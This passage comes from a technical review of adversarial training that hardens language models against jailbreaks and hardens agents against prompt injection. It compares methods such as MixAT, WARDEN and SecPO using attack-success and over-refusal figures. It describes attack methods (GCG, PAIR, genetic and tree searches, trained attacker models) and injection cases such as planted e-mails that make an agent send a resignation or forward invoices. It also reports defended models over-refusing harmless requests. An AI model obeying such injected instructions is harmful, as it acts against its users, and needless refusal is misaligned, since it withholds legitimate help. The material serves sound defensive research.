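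*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines real text with embedding-space perturbations. For half of the training examples, it has a language model rewrite the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority. It then searches for the worst embedding-space perturbation around the rewritten request. The uncertainty set becomes a collection of balls, one around each rewording, instead of a single ball around the original.

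Dékány and colleagues tested the methods on 40 HarmBench requests with seven attacks and reported how often at least one of the seven succeeded. This is closer to a worst case than an average, since a real attacker can try several methods. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. The results for Zephyr-7B are:

| Training | Estimated cost | GCG | Persuasive rewording | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
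|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | $20 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent | $8 | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Rewordings only | $9 | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | $11 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | $80 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

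R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but left the model vulnerable to persuasion, while training on rewordings had roughly the opposite result. MixAT protected against both. However, the 15% figure represents only six requests, with a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 29%. Results also vary between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a 40% success rate for PAIR against R2D2, compared with 7.5% here.

The latent method probably performed better when its developers applied it. Dékány and colleagues had trouble tuning it on Zephyr, and they couldn't reproduce the robustness of the Llama-3-8B model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. For 40% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against that released model, compared with 25% for MixAT on Llama-3-8B and 82.5% for CAT.

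MixAT caused more over-refusal on newer models. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the harmless requests before training and 40% afterwards. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model trained, MixAT lowered the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 7.5%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. The released latent model answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests, although Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 99.8% compliance on their own, easier set. A developer can reduce over-refusal after training by scaling down the changes that training made to the parameters. On Zephyr, keeping between half and all of the change gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

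The attacks must be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance against the original Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of test prompts, compared with 25% when the attacks were updated during training.

The savings over R2D2 are smaller when measured in GPU-hours or dollars than in passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues say that their approach needs 299 times fewer passes. Sheshadri and colleagues counted over 700 times fewer for theirs, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. In the table, CAT was about ten times cheaper than R2D2 in dollars. Even R2D2's $192 is a small sum for a company, though the cost would grow with the size of the model.

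### Why altered embeddings should protect against real words

CAT seems to protect the model beyond a small ball around each request, because it stops GCG. An attack that adds 20 tokens also adds 20 vectors, so the attacked prompt is outside that ball.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a linear transformer, a much simpler version of the design behind language models. Its prompt contains N solved examples, each an input and an output related by an unknown linear rule, followed by a new input. The model has to infer the rule from the examples and predict the new output. It multiplies each input by an embedding matrix before using it. During training, the attacker shifts the embedded examples by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last M examples before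 they are embedded, by up to ρ each, much as a jailbreak adds text at the end of a prompt.

With a single input variable of variance 1 and many examples, their solution for the trained model simplifies to

prediction = (estimated slope) × (new input) × w²/(w² + ε²)

where w is the embedding weight. Training against a larger ε makes the last factor smaller, so the prediction depends less on the examples, including any the attacker has changed. Suppose the true slope is 2, the new input is 1, and the attacker can push the estimated slope anywhere between −1 and 5. Without adversarial training, the prediction can be wrong by up to 3. With w = ε = 1, the factor is one half, so the prediction lies between −0.5 and 2.5 and is wrong by at most 2.5. The price is that the prediction is 1 instead of 2 when nobody attacks.

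For the general case, Fu and Wang prove a bound of the form

error under attack ≤ C₁ · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴)/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

Here σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The smallest of them is σ_min, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε in training lowers the first term, so training on attacks on embeddings can also protect against attacks on the original inputs.

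This is an upper limit on the error, so it can fall while the error doesn't. The proof is also for training on a simplified loss rather than the exact worst case, and C₂ doesn't shrink. As ε grows, the one-variable model ends up predicting zero whatever the examples are, which makes it impossible to manipulate but useless, much like a language model that refuses everything.

The tests on real models show that the protection carries over to text. Fu and Wang applied CAT to six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%. But the model also became much less useful. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 91% of the time before training and 16% afterwards.

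Fu and Wang added a penalty on how widely the singular values vary, because the bound is lower when they are neither very large nor very small. With the penalty, Vicuna-7B's score against the older model rose from 37% to 65%, though slightly more attacks succeeded, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 46% to 30%. The comparison is unfair because the runs with the penalty also gave the away and toward terms a fifth as much weight, which could by itself preserve usefulness. Making the penalty up to five times stronger had little consistent effect. All the runs used the same ε, so they didn't test the theory's main prediction.

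Xhonneux and colleagues varied ε on Gemma and found that larger values made the model more robust but less useful. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. A correlation that high would give their reported p-value of 0.0075 with only four data points.

Training against one kind of attack does not always protect a model against others. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from embedding-space attacks when they trained a model against prompt injection. Even for jailbreaks, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a trained model may refuse an elaborately optimized attack, then comply if the user puts the request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. They trace this to the average over requests in the min-max formula, not the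 search around each one. The training set contains so few requests that whole regions of ordinary language are far from all of them.

Hu and colleagues address this by generating more requests, working backwards from harmful answers. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text. They give it a harmful answer and have it write 1,000 prompts that could have led there. They keep the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 kinds of harm, 1,600 in total, and run CAT on these. They report much better robustness than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

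Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds B, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most t in total variation distance, then the average worst-case loss on the two differs by at most 2Bt. With B = 10 and t = 0.05, the difference is at most 1. The strength of this guarantee depends on how closely the diffusion model's prompts match real ones, and nobody can measure t directly because the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. They also set ε to infinity and limited the attacker only by the number of search steps. Their uncertainty set therefore has no stated boundary that would define which changes the trained model should withstand.

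### WARDEN: more weight on the hardest prompts

CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over the attacked prompts in a batch. If a model handles most of them well, the few on which it still complies have little influence on the average. WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keeps these methods' attacks and changes only the averaging, for which it uses the KL form of DRO. The temperature controls how far the weight shifts towards prompts with a high loss.

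The developer sets the radius of the KL ball, often to 0.1. At that radius, the hardest fifth of a batch can receive at most about 40% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. WARDEN either learns the temperature gradually along with the model's parameters or recomputes the best value for every batch. A small constant keeps the temperature above zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 40 HarmBench requests. They used four attacks: the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate, followed by the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

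| Model and base method | Without WARDEN | Learned temperature | Recomputed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.50% / 90% | 3.88% / 100% | 6.25% / 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62% / 97.5% | 19.75% / 55% | 12.13% / 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.25% / 97.5% | 0.00% / 100% | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00% / 100% | 5.62% / 95% | 5.75% / 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12% / 97.5% | 38.63% / 95% | 20.63% / 95% |
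| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.63% / 97.5% | 7.75% / 97.5% | 6.50% / 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0.00% / 85% | 0.25% / 97.5% | 0.13% / 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25% / 100% | 0.00% / 65% | 4.50% / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.13% / 90% | 1.25% / 100% | – |

The clearest success is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where recomputing the temperature cut the average attack success rate from 44.12% to 20.63% with almost no increase in over-refusal. All four attacks became less effective, and GCG's success rate fell from 55% to 27.5%. Many of the other improvements are differences of only a few requests out of 40, on one or two of the attacks.

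Some of the gains also came with heavy over-refusal. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the main exception, but Zephyr-7B did worse with CAPO, answering 55% or fewer. A likely reason is that WARDEN increases the pressure to refuse the hardest prompts without adding pressure to be helpful, and CAPO has no utility term to offset this. On Llama-2-7B, however, CAPO with WARDEN refused fewer harmless requests than CAPO alone.

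The method needs careful tuning. On Mistral-7B, holding the temperature fixed gave an average attack success rate of 53.6% in one setting, worse than CAPO without reweighting. A radius much above 0.1 also made the model less robust, perhaps because training concentrated on a few unusual prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose separate settings for each combination of model and base method.

The choice of attacks makes all these models look safer than they are. Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 6.25% against Llama-3-8B trained with CAT. When Dékány and colleagues trained the same model with the same method, PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests. WARDEN's tests include neither PAIR nor persuasive rewording, so they can't show whether reweighting helps against the attacks CAT handles worst. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing the hardest known attacks doesn't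 guarantee protection against very different ones.

### Newer models, longer conversations and stronger attackers

The largest model in any of these training experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 or 8 billion. Size alone may not change the results much. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports the same for seven models with 3 to 14 billion. But a more capable model can understand requests that a small one can't, such as those in code or rare languages, which gives the attacker more ways to ask.

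Current frontier models resist most, but not all, automated attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that two attacks that rewrite the request succeeded on 2.7% to 8.2% of harmful requests against three Anthropic models. The newest of the three was the most vulnerable. These figures don't show how much adversarial training would add to a frontier model's other safety measures.

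The models trained with CAT, MixAT and WARDEN also answer directly, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought. The toward term rewards refusing immediately after the request. For a reasoning model, the developer would have to decide what the reasoning before the refusal should contain, and an attacker might be able to influence that reasoning without making the harmful answer more likely at the start of the output.

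Long conversations raise a similar difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues test a many-shot attack, which uses a long prompt, but the attacker writes all of it in advance. In a real conversation, an attacker can ask a series of questions that each seem harmless and adjust them to the replies. The inner problem would then be a search over whole conversations, with the model generating a new reply at every turn, and the training pairs would need to specify the turn at which the model should refuse.

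The most important gap is the lack of strong adaptive tests, because CAT, MixAT and WARDEN were tested mainly against standard attacks with standard settings. GCG and PAIR do adjust their prompts to the model, but nobody redesigned them to exploit weaknesses of the particular defence. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests a different defence against a more demanding attacker, a second language model trained by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks for one fixed target. An automated judge scores each of the target's replies, and the attacker builds on its most successful prompts and can also draw on a library of known jailbreaks.

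Simko and colleagues also question the goal of training. Their defence trains a model that fails to refuse to give a useless answer, such as advice to build malware by tapping the Ctrl key three times, rather than a usable one. Automated judges often count these useless answers as harmful, so such a defence can make successful attacks less dangerous without a matching fall in the measured success rate. A developer who trains only to lower that rate treats useless and usable answers as equally bad.

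## Hardening an agent against instructions hidden in its data

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or an email program, to carry out a task. If a user asks an agent to summarize emails in which an attacker has planted an instruction to forward invoices, the agent should write the same summary it would have written without that instruction.

This makes prompt injection a better fit for the min-max formula than jailbreaks are. The formula's fixed label is correct here, because the right answer stays the same whatever the attacker adds to the data. Nobody has to write that answer by hand, because the undefended model produces it when it reads the clean data. If x_clean is the user's request with the original data, and x_inj is the same request with an injected instruction in the data, the goal is

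p_defended(reply | x_inj) = p_undefended(reply | x_clean)

If this holds for every injection, including an empty one, the model is secure and as useful as it was before.

The agent also has to distinguish data from the user's request. Developers therefore put the request in one type of message, and web pages, e-mails and other tool outputs in another. The software that assembles the prompt prevents text in a data message from being labelled as a request, though an attacker can still write text that looks like one. The uncertainty set then contains any text an attacker could place in the data messages. Ignoring all instructions in those messages is the wrong goal when users want the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps in a manual.

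### Meta-SecAlign and its weakness

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, train a model towards this goal with pairs of replies. They start from a general collection of requests, some of which come with data to work on, such as a request for a recipe with the name of a dish. They insert a second, unrelated request into the data, such as a question about the history of yoga. The preferred reply is the recipe and the rejected reply is the answer about yoga. The undefended model writes both, the first from the clean input and the second from the unrelated request alone. Training uses the DPO loss to favour the recipe when the input contains both requests.

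The method corrects two faults in an earlier one, SecAlign. SecAlign always injected the unrelated request at the end of the data, which taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that can be the user's own request. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained this way sometimes answered users with an empty message, and it completed 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office jobs. When Chen and colleagues put about half the injections at the beginning instead, the model completed 84.5%.

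SecAlign also took its training replies from an old dataset written by a much weaker model. With those replies, the Llama model again completed only 15.5% of the AgentDojo tasks. Replies from GPT-5 raised this to 57.7%, but injections then succeeded 28.5% of the time on another test of agents, compared with 0.5% when the Llama model wrote its own replies. Chen and colleagues think that replies from a different model divert training towards copying a style.

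Meta-SecAlign trains on fixed attacks and works well against them. In October 2026, a partly different team, also led by Sizhe Chen, showed that it is much less effective against an attacker who adapts. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign and tested it on SEP, a set of short tasks with an injected instruction in the data. Fixed injections succeeded on 1.8% of the tasks, while a search that could try 800 injections per task succeeded on 89.1%. On AgentDojo, only 2.2% of the fixed attacks succeeded against a defended Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, but the search succeeded on 78.8% of tasks, slightly below the 81.3% for the undefended model.

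### Giving the reference model the clean input

Chen and colleagues blame both the weak training attacks and the DPO loss, and their method, SecPO, changes both. DPO compares the model in training with a fixed reference, the undefended model. Write y⁺ for the correct reply, y⁻ for the reply to the injected request, p for the model in training and p₀ for the undefended model. The DPO margin is

m = β · { [log p(y⁺ | x_inj) − log p(y⁻ | x_inj)] − [log p₀(y⁺ | x_inj) − log p₀(y⁻ | x_inj)] }

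and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The first bracket is the trained model's preference for the correct reply, and the second is the reference model's. The reference model reads the injected input, so the second bracket describes a model that the attacker has already misled. Training therefore measures its progress from a bad starting point, and it slows down once the model is moderately better than that.

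SecPO replaces x_inj with x_clean in the second bracket and changes nothing else. The trained model still receives the injected input, but its preference for the correct reply is now compared with the undefended model's preference when there is no attack.

Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose the undefended model gives the wrong reply a log-probability 20 higher than the correct reply when the input contains the injection, and 100 lower when the input is clean. Training starts from the undefended model, so the initial DPO margin is 0 and the initial SecPO margin is 0.1 × (−20 − 100) = −12. An example's effect on the parameters is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This factor is 0.5 for DPO and almost exactly 1 for SecPO.

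Now suppose that, after some training, the model prefers the correct reply by 20 despite the injection. The DPO margin is 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 4, and the pull has fallen to 0.018. The SecPO margin is 0.1 × (20 − 100) = −8, and the pull is still nearly 1. DPO will therefore change the model very little on this example, even though the injection still has a large effect.

For any one example, both losses move the parameters in the same direction, but they weight examples differently. If an injection barely affects the undefended model, lowering its preference for the correct reply from 100 to 90, the SecPO margin starts at only −1 and the pull at 0.73. SecPO therefore concentrates on the injections that work. WARDEN does something similar for jailbreaks, but takes its weights from the current losses.

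On the same fixed attacks, DPO reduced the log-probability of the wrong replies to about −400, and SecPO reduced it to about −700. Chen and colleagues also prove that minimizing the SecPO loss is equivalent to maximizing a reward for secure replies while staying close to the ideal model. To prove this, they assume that the preference labels follow a particular random model, and they acknowledge that their fixed labels may not.

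### Searching for stronger training attacks

The other half of SecPO is adversarial training, with a version of PAIR as the search. For each training example:

1. The program takes a request with its data and chooses a second request to inject. The correct and incorrect replies come from the undefended model, as in Meta-SecAlign.
2. It writes eight different versions of the injection, each the start of a separate search.
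3. The model in training replies to all eight injected inputs.
4. A judge, another language model, scores each reply from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection, and suggests improvements.
5. An attacker model reads the recent attempts, scores and suggestions, and proposes eight new versions.
6. After 30 rounds of replies and scores, the program keeps the injection with the highest score, whether or not it fully succeeded.
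7. The program updates the parameters with the SecPO loss on the injections it has kept.

The attacker here maximizes a judge's score, while the defender minimizes a loss on two stored replies. Robey and colleagues recommended similarly separate objectives for image classifiers.

The training set has 19,157 examples, so the search needs 8 × 30 × 19,157, or about 4.6 million, responses from the model in training. The attacker and the judge each produce almost as many, for a total of nearly 14 million model calls. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Half of the GPUs ran the attacked model and half did the training. Chen and colleagues accessed the attacker and judge, both Gemini models, over the internet, so the 288 GPU-hours don't include their computation.

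The search is practical mainly because it runs in parallel. Each update uses 256 examples, and the program sends the queries for all of them at once. Each search still has to go through its 30 rounds in order, but the whole run has only about 75 updates.

### Reusing the stored attacks

Chen and colleagues saved the injections from the Llama run and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times the size. Qwen itself generated the correct and incorrect replies. Reusing the injections removed the need for a search, so training took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours, a fifth of the Llama figure.

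This isn't strictly adversarial training, because the attacks weren't generated against the model being trained. For jailbreaks, Dékány and colleagues found that attacks prepared in advance gave much weaker protection than fresh ones. But their prepared attacks all targeted the original model, while the SecPO collection comes from a search against a model that was becoming more resistant. Training on the stored attacks protected Qwen about as well as it had Llama. Chen and colleagues didn't run the full search on Qwen, so nobody knows how much more protection it would have given.

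The same injections also improved SecOPD, a different training method meant for models that reason before they answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced only SecOPD's injections with their own, the success rate of the 800-attempt search on SEP fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and that of fixed attacks on DTaP, a large set of realistic agent tasks, fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. A developer who can't run the search can therefore get much of the benefit by training on injections from someone else's search.

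### Results against adaptive attacks

Chen and colleagues added the two changes one at a time to separate their effects, then attacked each model on 1,024 SEP tasks. They used three attacks, none of which appeared in training. The genetic search, from Nasr and colleagues, keeps a population of injections and builds new ones from the most successful. TAP explores a branching tree of rewordings. Both had 800 attempts per task. PISmith trains a small language model by reinforcement learning to attack one target, then gets ten attempts per task. The table gives attack success rates.

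| Model and training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| with searched attacks, DPO loss | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| with searched attacks, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| with stored attacks, DPO loss | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
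| with stored attacks, SecPO loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, most of the improvement came from the stronger training attacks, which reduced the genetic search's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%. The new loss then reduced it to 12.3%. On Qwen, the loss mattered more, perhaps because the stored attacks suited Qwen less well and the loss made better use of them.

The protection carried over to agents, even though the training examples were all single requests with no tools. On 80 AgentDojo tasks, the genetic search succeeded 8.8% of the time against the SecPO version of Qwen, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. With so few tasks the 8.8% is a rough figure, but the difference is far too large to be chance. On 1,838 DTaP tasks, fixed attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against the SecPO version, compared with 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 50.8% against the undefended model. Training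 on text also protected Qwen against instructions written on images. An attack with 1,600 attempts succeeded 77–100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign but never against the SecPO version.

All of Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo tests also used a simple measure that repeats the user's request to the agent, although they describe the result as that of their defence alone. The undefended model and Meta-SecAlign were tested with this measure too, so the comparison is fair, but SecPO without the measure might do worse than 8.8%.

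Training hardly changed the models' usefulness. Over six tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, Qwen's average went from 88.9% to 89.1%, and Llama's from 46.9% to 47.5%. When there was no attack, Qwen completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% before training. In AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plan according to what it finds in the data, Qwen completed 71.7% of tasks, the same as before training. A model that had learned to distrust all data would have failed those tasks. The jailbreak defences tested on similar models caused much more over-refusal, probably because they had to teach the model to refuse, whereas SecPO's preferred reply is always a helpful answer to the user.

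### What a successful attack costs

On AgentDojo, a successful genetic search needed an average of 227 attempts and $34.90 against SecPO, compared with 109 attempts and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. The median cost rose by a similar factor, from $2.56 to $13.20. The SecPO averages come from only seven successes and exclude what an attacker would spend on failed searches.

Even $35 is little protection for an agent with access to a bank account, and the price depends heavily on which model the attacker uses. These searches used Gemini 2.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 tasks (under $2.50 per task), even if every search uses its full 800 attempts. If the cheaper models find attacks as reliably, most of the added cost disappears.

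### A failed shortcut and the remaining attacks

Embedding-space perturbations would avoid the slow search over text, as they do in training against jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama by adding ten adjustable vectors to each injection and optimizing them for five or ten steps before each model update. They tested three positions for the vectors. Fixed SEP attacks succeeded 2.2–7.0% of the time against the resulting models, compared with 1.8% after ordinary Meta-SecAlign training. Some of the models were also much less capable. The one trained with vectors between sentences and ten optimization steps scored 69.7% on a mathematics test, compared with 84.4% for Meta-SecAlign.

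This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the trials used only the DPO loss and the table of results covers only fixed attacks, against which Meta-SecAlign had little room to improve. Meta-SecAlign is mainly vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which the perturbed models might have resisted better.

SecPO assumes that the agent receives correct labels for trusted and untrusted text and that the user is honest, which may not be true in use. The main experiments turned off Qwen's reasoning, and Chen and colleagues leave training reasoning models with the SecPO loss to future work. The attacker in the main tests has no access to the model's parameters, but anyone can download the parameters of an openly released model. In a separate test on Llama, the gradient-based GCG attack succeeded 5.8% of the time. An attack that imitates the markers between messages succeeded 10.6% of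 the time, slightly more often than against the model trained with DPO on the same kind of attacks.

Chen and colleagues read the successful attacks on DTaP and AgentDojo and found that many presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. Another kind of attack contains no instruction. For instance, a false bug report could lead a programming agent to decide for itself to install a harmful package. The training pairs don't cover this case, and the correct response is harder to define because an agent has to believe some of what it reads to do its work.

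### Training the attacker too

SecPO uses an off-the-shelf model as its attacker. The attacker's prompts adapt to the defender, but its parameters stay the same. Other researchers train the attacker as well, so that its attacks improve as the agent gets better at resisting them.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ARLAS, in which an attacker model adds text to the web pages an agent visits, trying to make the agent reveal invented private details such as a password. The attacker gains a point if the details leak, and the agent gains one if it finishes its task without a leak. Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, although both models lose a point if the agent fails its task without leaking the details.

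When an agent and an attacker model train only against each other, the agent can learn to resist a new trick, forget how to resist an old one, and have to relearn that when the attacker returns to the old trick. ARLAS therefore keeps every earlier version of the attacker and chooses one at random for each practice task.

On web tasks not used in training, the final attacker succeeded 55% of the time against the original Gemma3 12B and 34% against the trained version. Training without the earlier attackers left its success rate at 41%. With no attack, the trained agent completed 56% of tasks, up from 38%, but training on the tasks alone also raised the completion rate. Training did not protect the second model, Qwen3 14B, against its strongest attacker, which succeeded 12% of the time before training and 17% after.

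The protection mostly didn't carry over to the new tasks and attacks in AgentDojo, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen. These fixed attacks rarely worked on the original models, so there was little room for improvement, but the results also give no reason to expect that ARLAS would withstand a search with 800 attempts.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let the attacker inject instructions several times during one task and see how the agent reacted to earlier attempts. They first train the attacker on successful attacks by stronger models, then train attacker and agent together, sometimes against earlier versions of each other. The agent scores 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 for obeying an injection, even if it also finishes the task. In the last stage, the trained attackers attack two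 more capable models, and the agent learns from 5,760 examples in which those models resisted and finished the task.

The agent, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, followed injected instructions in 41.3% of adaptive test cases before training. The rate fell to 25.8% after the joint training and to 0.2% after the last stage. The share of cases in which the agent finished the task safely rose from 39.6% to 54.8% and then to 76.2%.

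So most of the gain came from imitating stronger models, which is not robust optimization. To show what the joint training added, the table cross-compares attack success rates for agents that all learned from the same number of examples produced by the same stronger models.

| Starting model | Examples under fixed attacks | Examples under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
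| After joint training | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Imitation alone under fixed attacks did better than joint training alone. But the trained attackers made the examples more useful, and the jointly trained agent learned more from them.

The 0.2% shouldn't be compared with SecPO's 8.8%, because it is the success rate of a single run by an attacker built from the same 9-billion-parameter model as the agent. When Zhang and colleagues gave four stored attackers two runs each, at least one succeeded in 5.0% of cases. In separate tests with attacks written by GPT-5.4, the success rate was 14.1%, and the last stage of training had lowered it by less than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different attackers could expose weaknesses that attackers from the same model family miss.

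A third design, *AdvSim2Real* (2026), stores old injected texts rather than old attackers and retries them on the current agent to see which still work. The agent practises on pages generated by a model that imitates the web. An attack counts only if the agent would have completed the same task without it, so the agent's ordinary mistakes aren't counted as successful attacks. The study measures only how often the agent completes its task, not how often an attacker achieves their goal.

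### Adversarial training in commercial agents

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train their agents against prompt injection on a far larger scale than university researchers can, but publish much less about how they do it.

Google described its work on Gemini in the May 2025 report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, group this work with methods in which a language model repeatedly revises injections and the developer trains the agent on the results. They object that people must still supply the first injections and the ways of changing them, which limits the variety of attacks. With their own version of this approach, the AgentDojo success rate for Gemma was 6.5%, compared with 6.3% without training. This result is weak evidence about Gemini because it comes from a small model trained by another team.

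Anthropic explained its approach in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. During reinforcement learning, the model meets injections in simulated web pages and earns a reward for recognizing them and refusing to comply. Anthropic also runs classifiers over all untrusted text the model reads, and employs people to look for new attacks. It published these success rates for an attacker that combines known techniques against its browser extension:

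| Model | Model alone | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards cut the attack success rate by more than four-fifths. Changing only the model makes a smaller difference, which can't be attributed to training against injections because the models differ in many other ways.

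The rates also look lower than they would under the method used for SecPO. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, but Anthropic counted the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one did. If the attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance of success per attack would mean a 76% chance of at least one success in 100. The true figure could be much lower, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate it.

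OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a cycle of attack and retraining for the agent in its Atlas browser. A language model trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. This model then revises the injection and tries again several times. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks it fails to resist, and uses the same attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI had already given all Atlas users a retrained model, but it published no attack success rates.

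*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) gives a much fuller account. It describes an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and trained against many defending models at once. Against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced several defenders with different weaknesses, it had to study each one. The attacker may change only one tool response or a few unimportant files, and it can test its attacks on the defender before it submits one. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent main models.

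OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker attackers for each model since GPT-5.2. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition that it hadn't trained on, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the attacks that people had written for that competition. It did less well on the hardest tests, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. OpenAI had trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for these tests, along with some whole datasets and the entire field of programming.

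GPT-Red helped both to train GPT-5.6 and to produce the 4% figure. Wallace and colleagues varied the scenarios, but an attacker that works differently might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. They also note that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red never generates.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anyone who pays for access to a model can attack it. Chen and colleagues ran the genetic search from their SecPO tests on two commercial models and collected published results for others on the same 80 AgentDojo tasks:

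| Model | Reasoning setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | High | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | None | 8.8% |

The drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is consistent with OpenAI's account of steady progress, though GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning. Gemini's high rates show that whatever training Google had done by then didn't stop a persistent attacker. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 14.3% comes from a different study with other tasks and attacks, so it can't be ranked with the others.

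Such tests can't show why a commercial model resists attacks. Outsiders can't retrain GPT-5.5 without the adversarial examples to measure their effect, as Chen and colleagues did with Qwen. They usually can't tell whether the model ignored an injection or a hidden classifier caught it. They also lack the companies' attackers and full attack sets, so they can't repeat the internal tests or judge how closely the test attacks resemble the training attacks.

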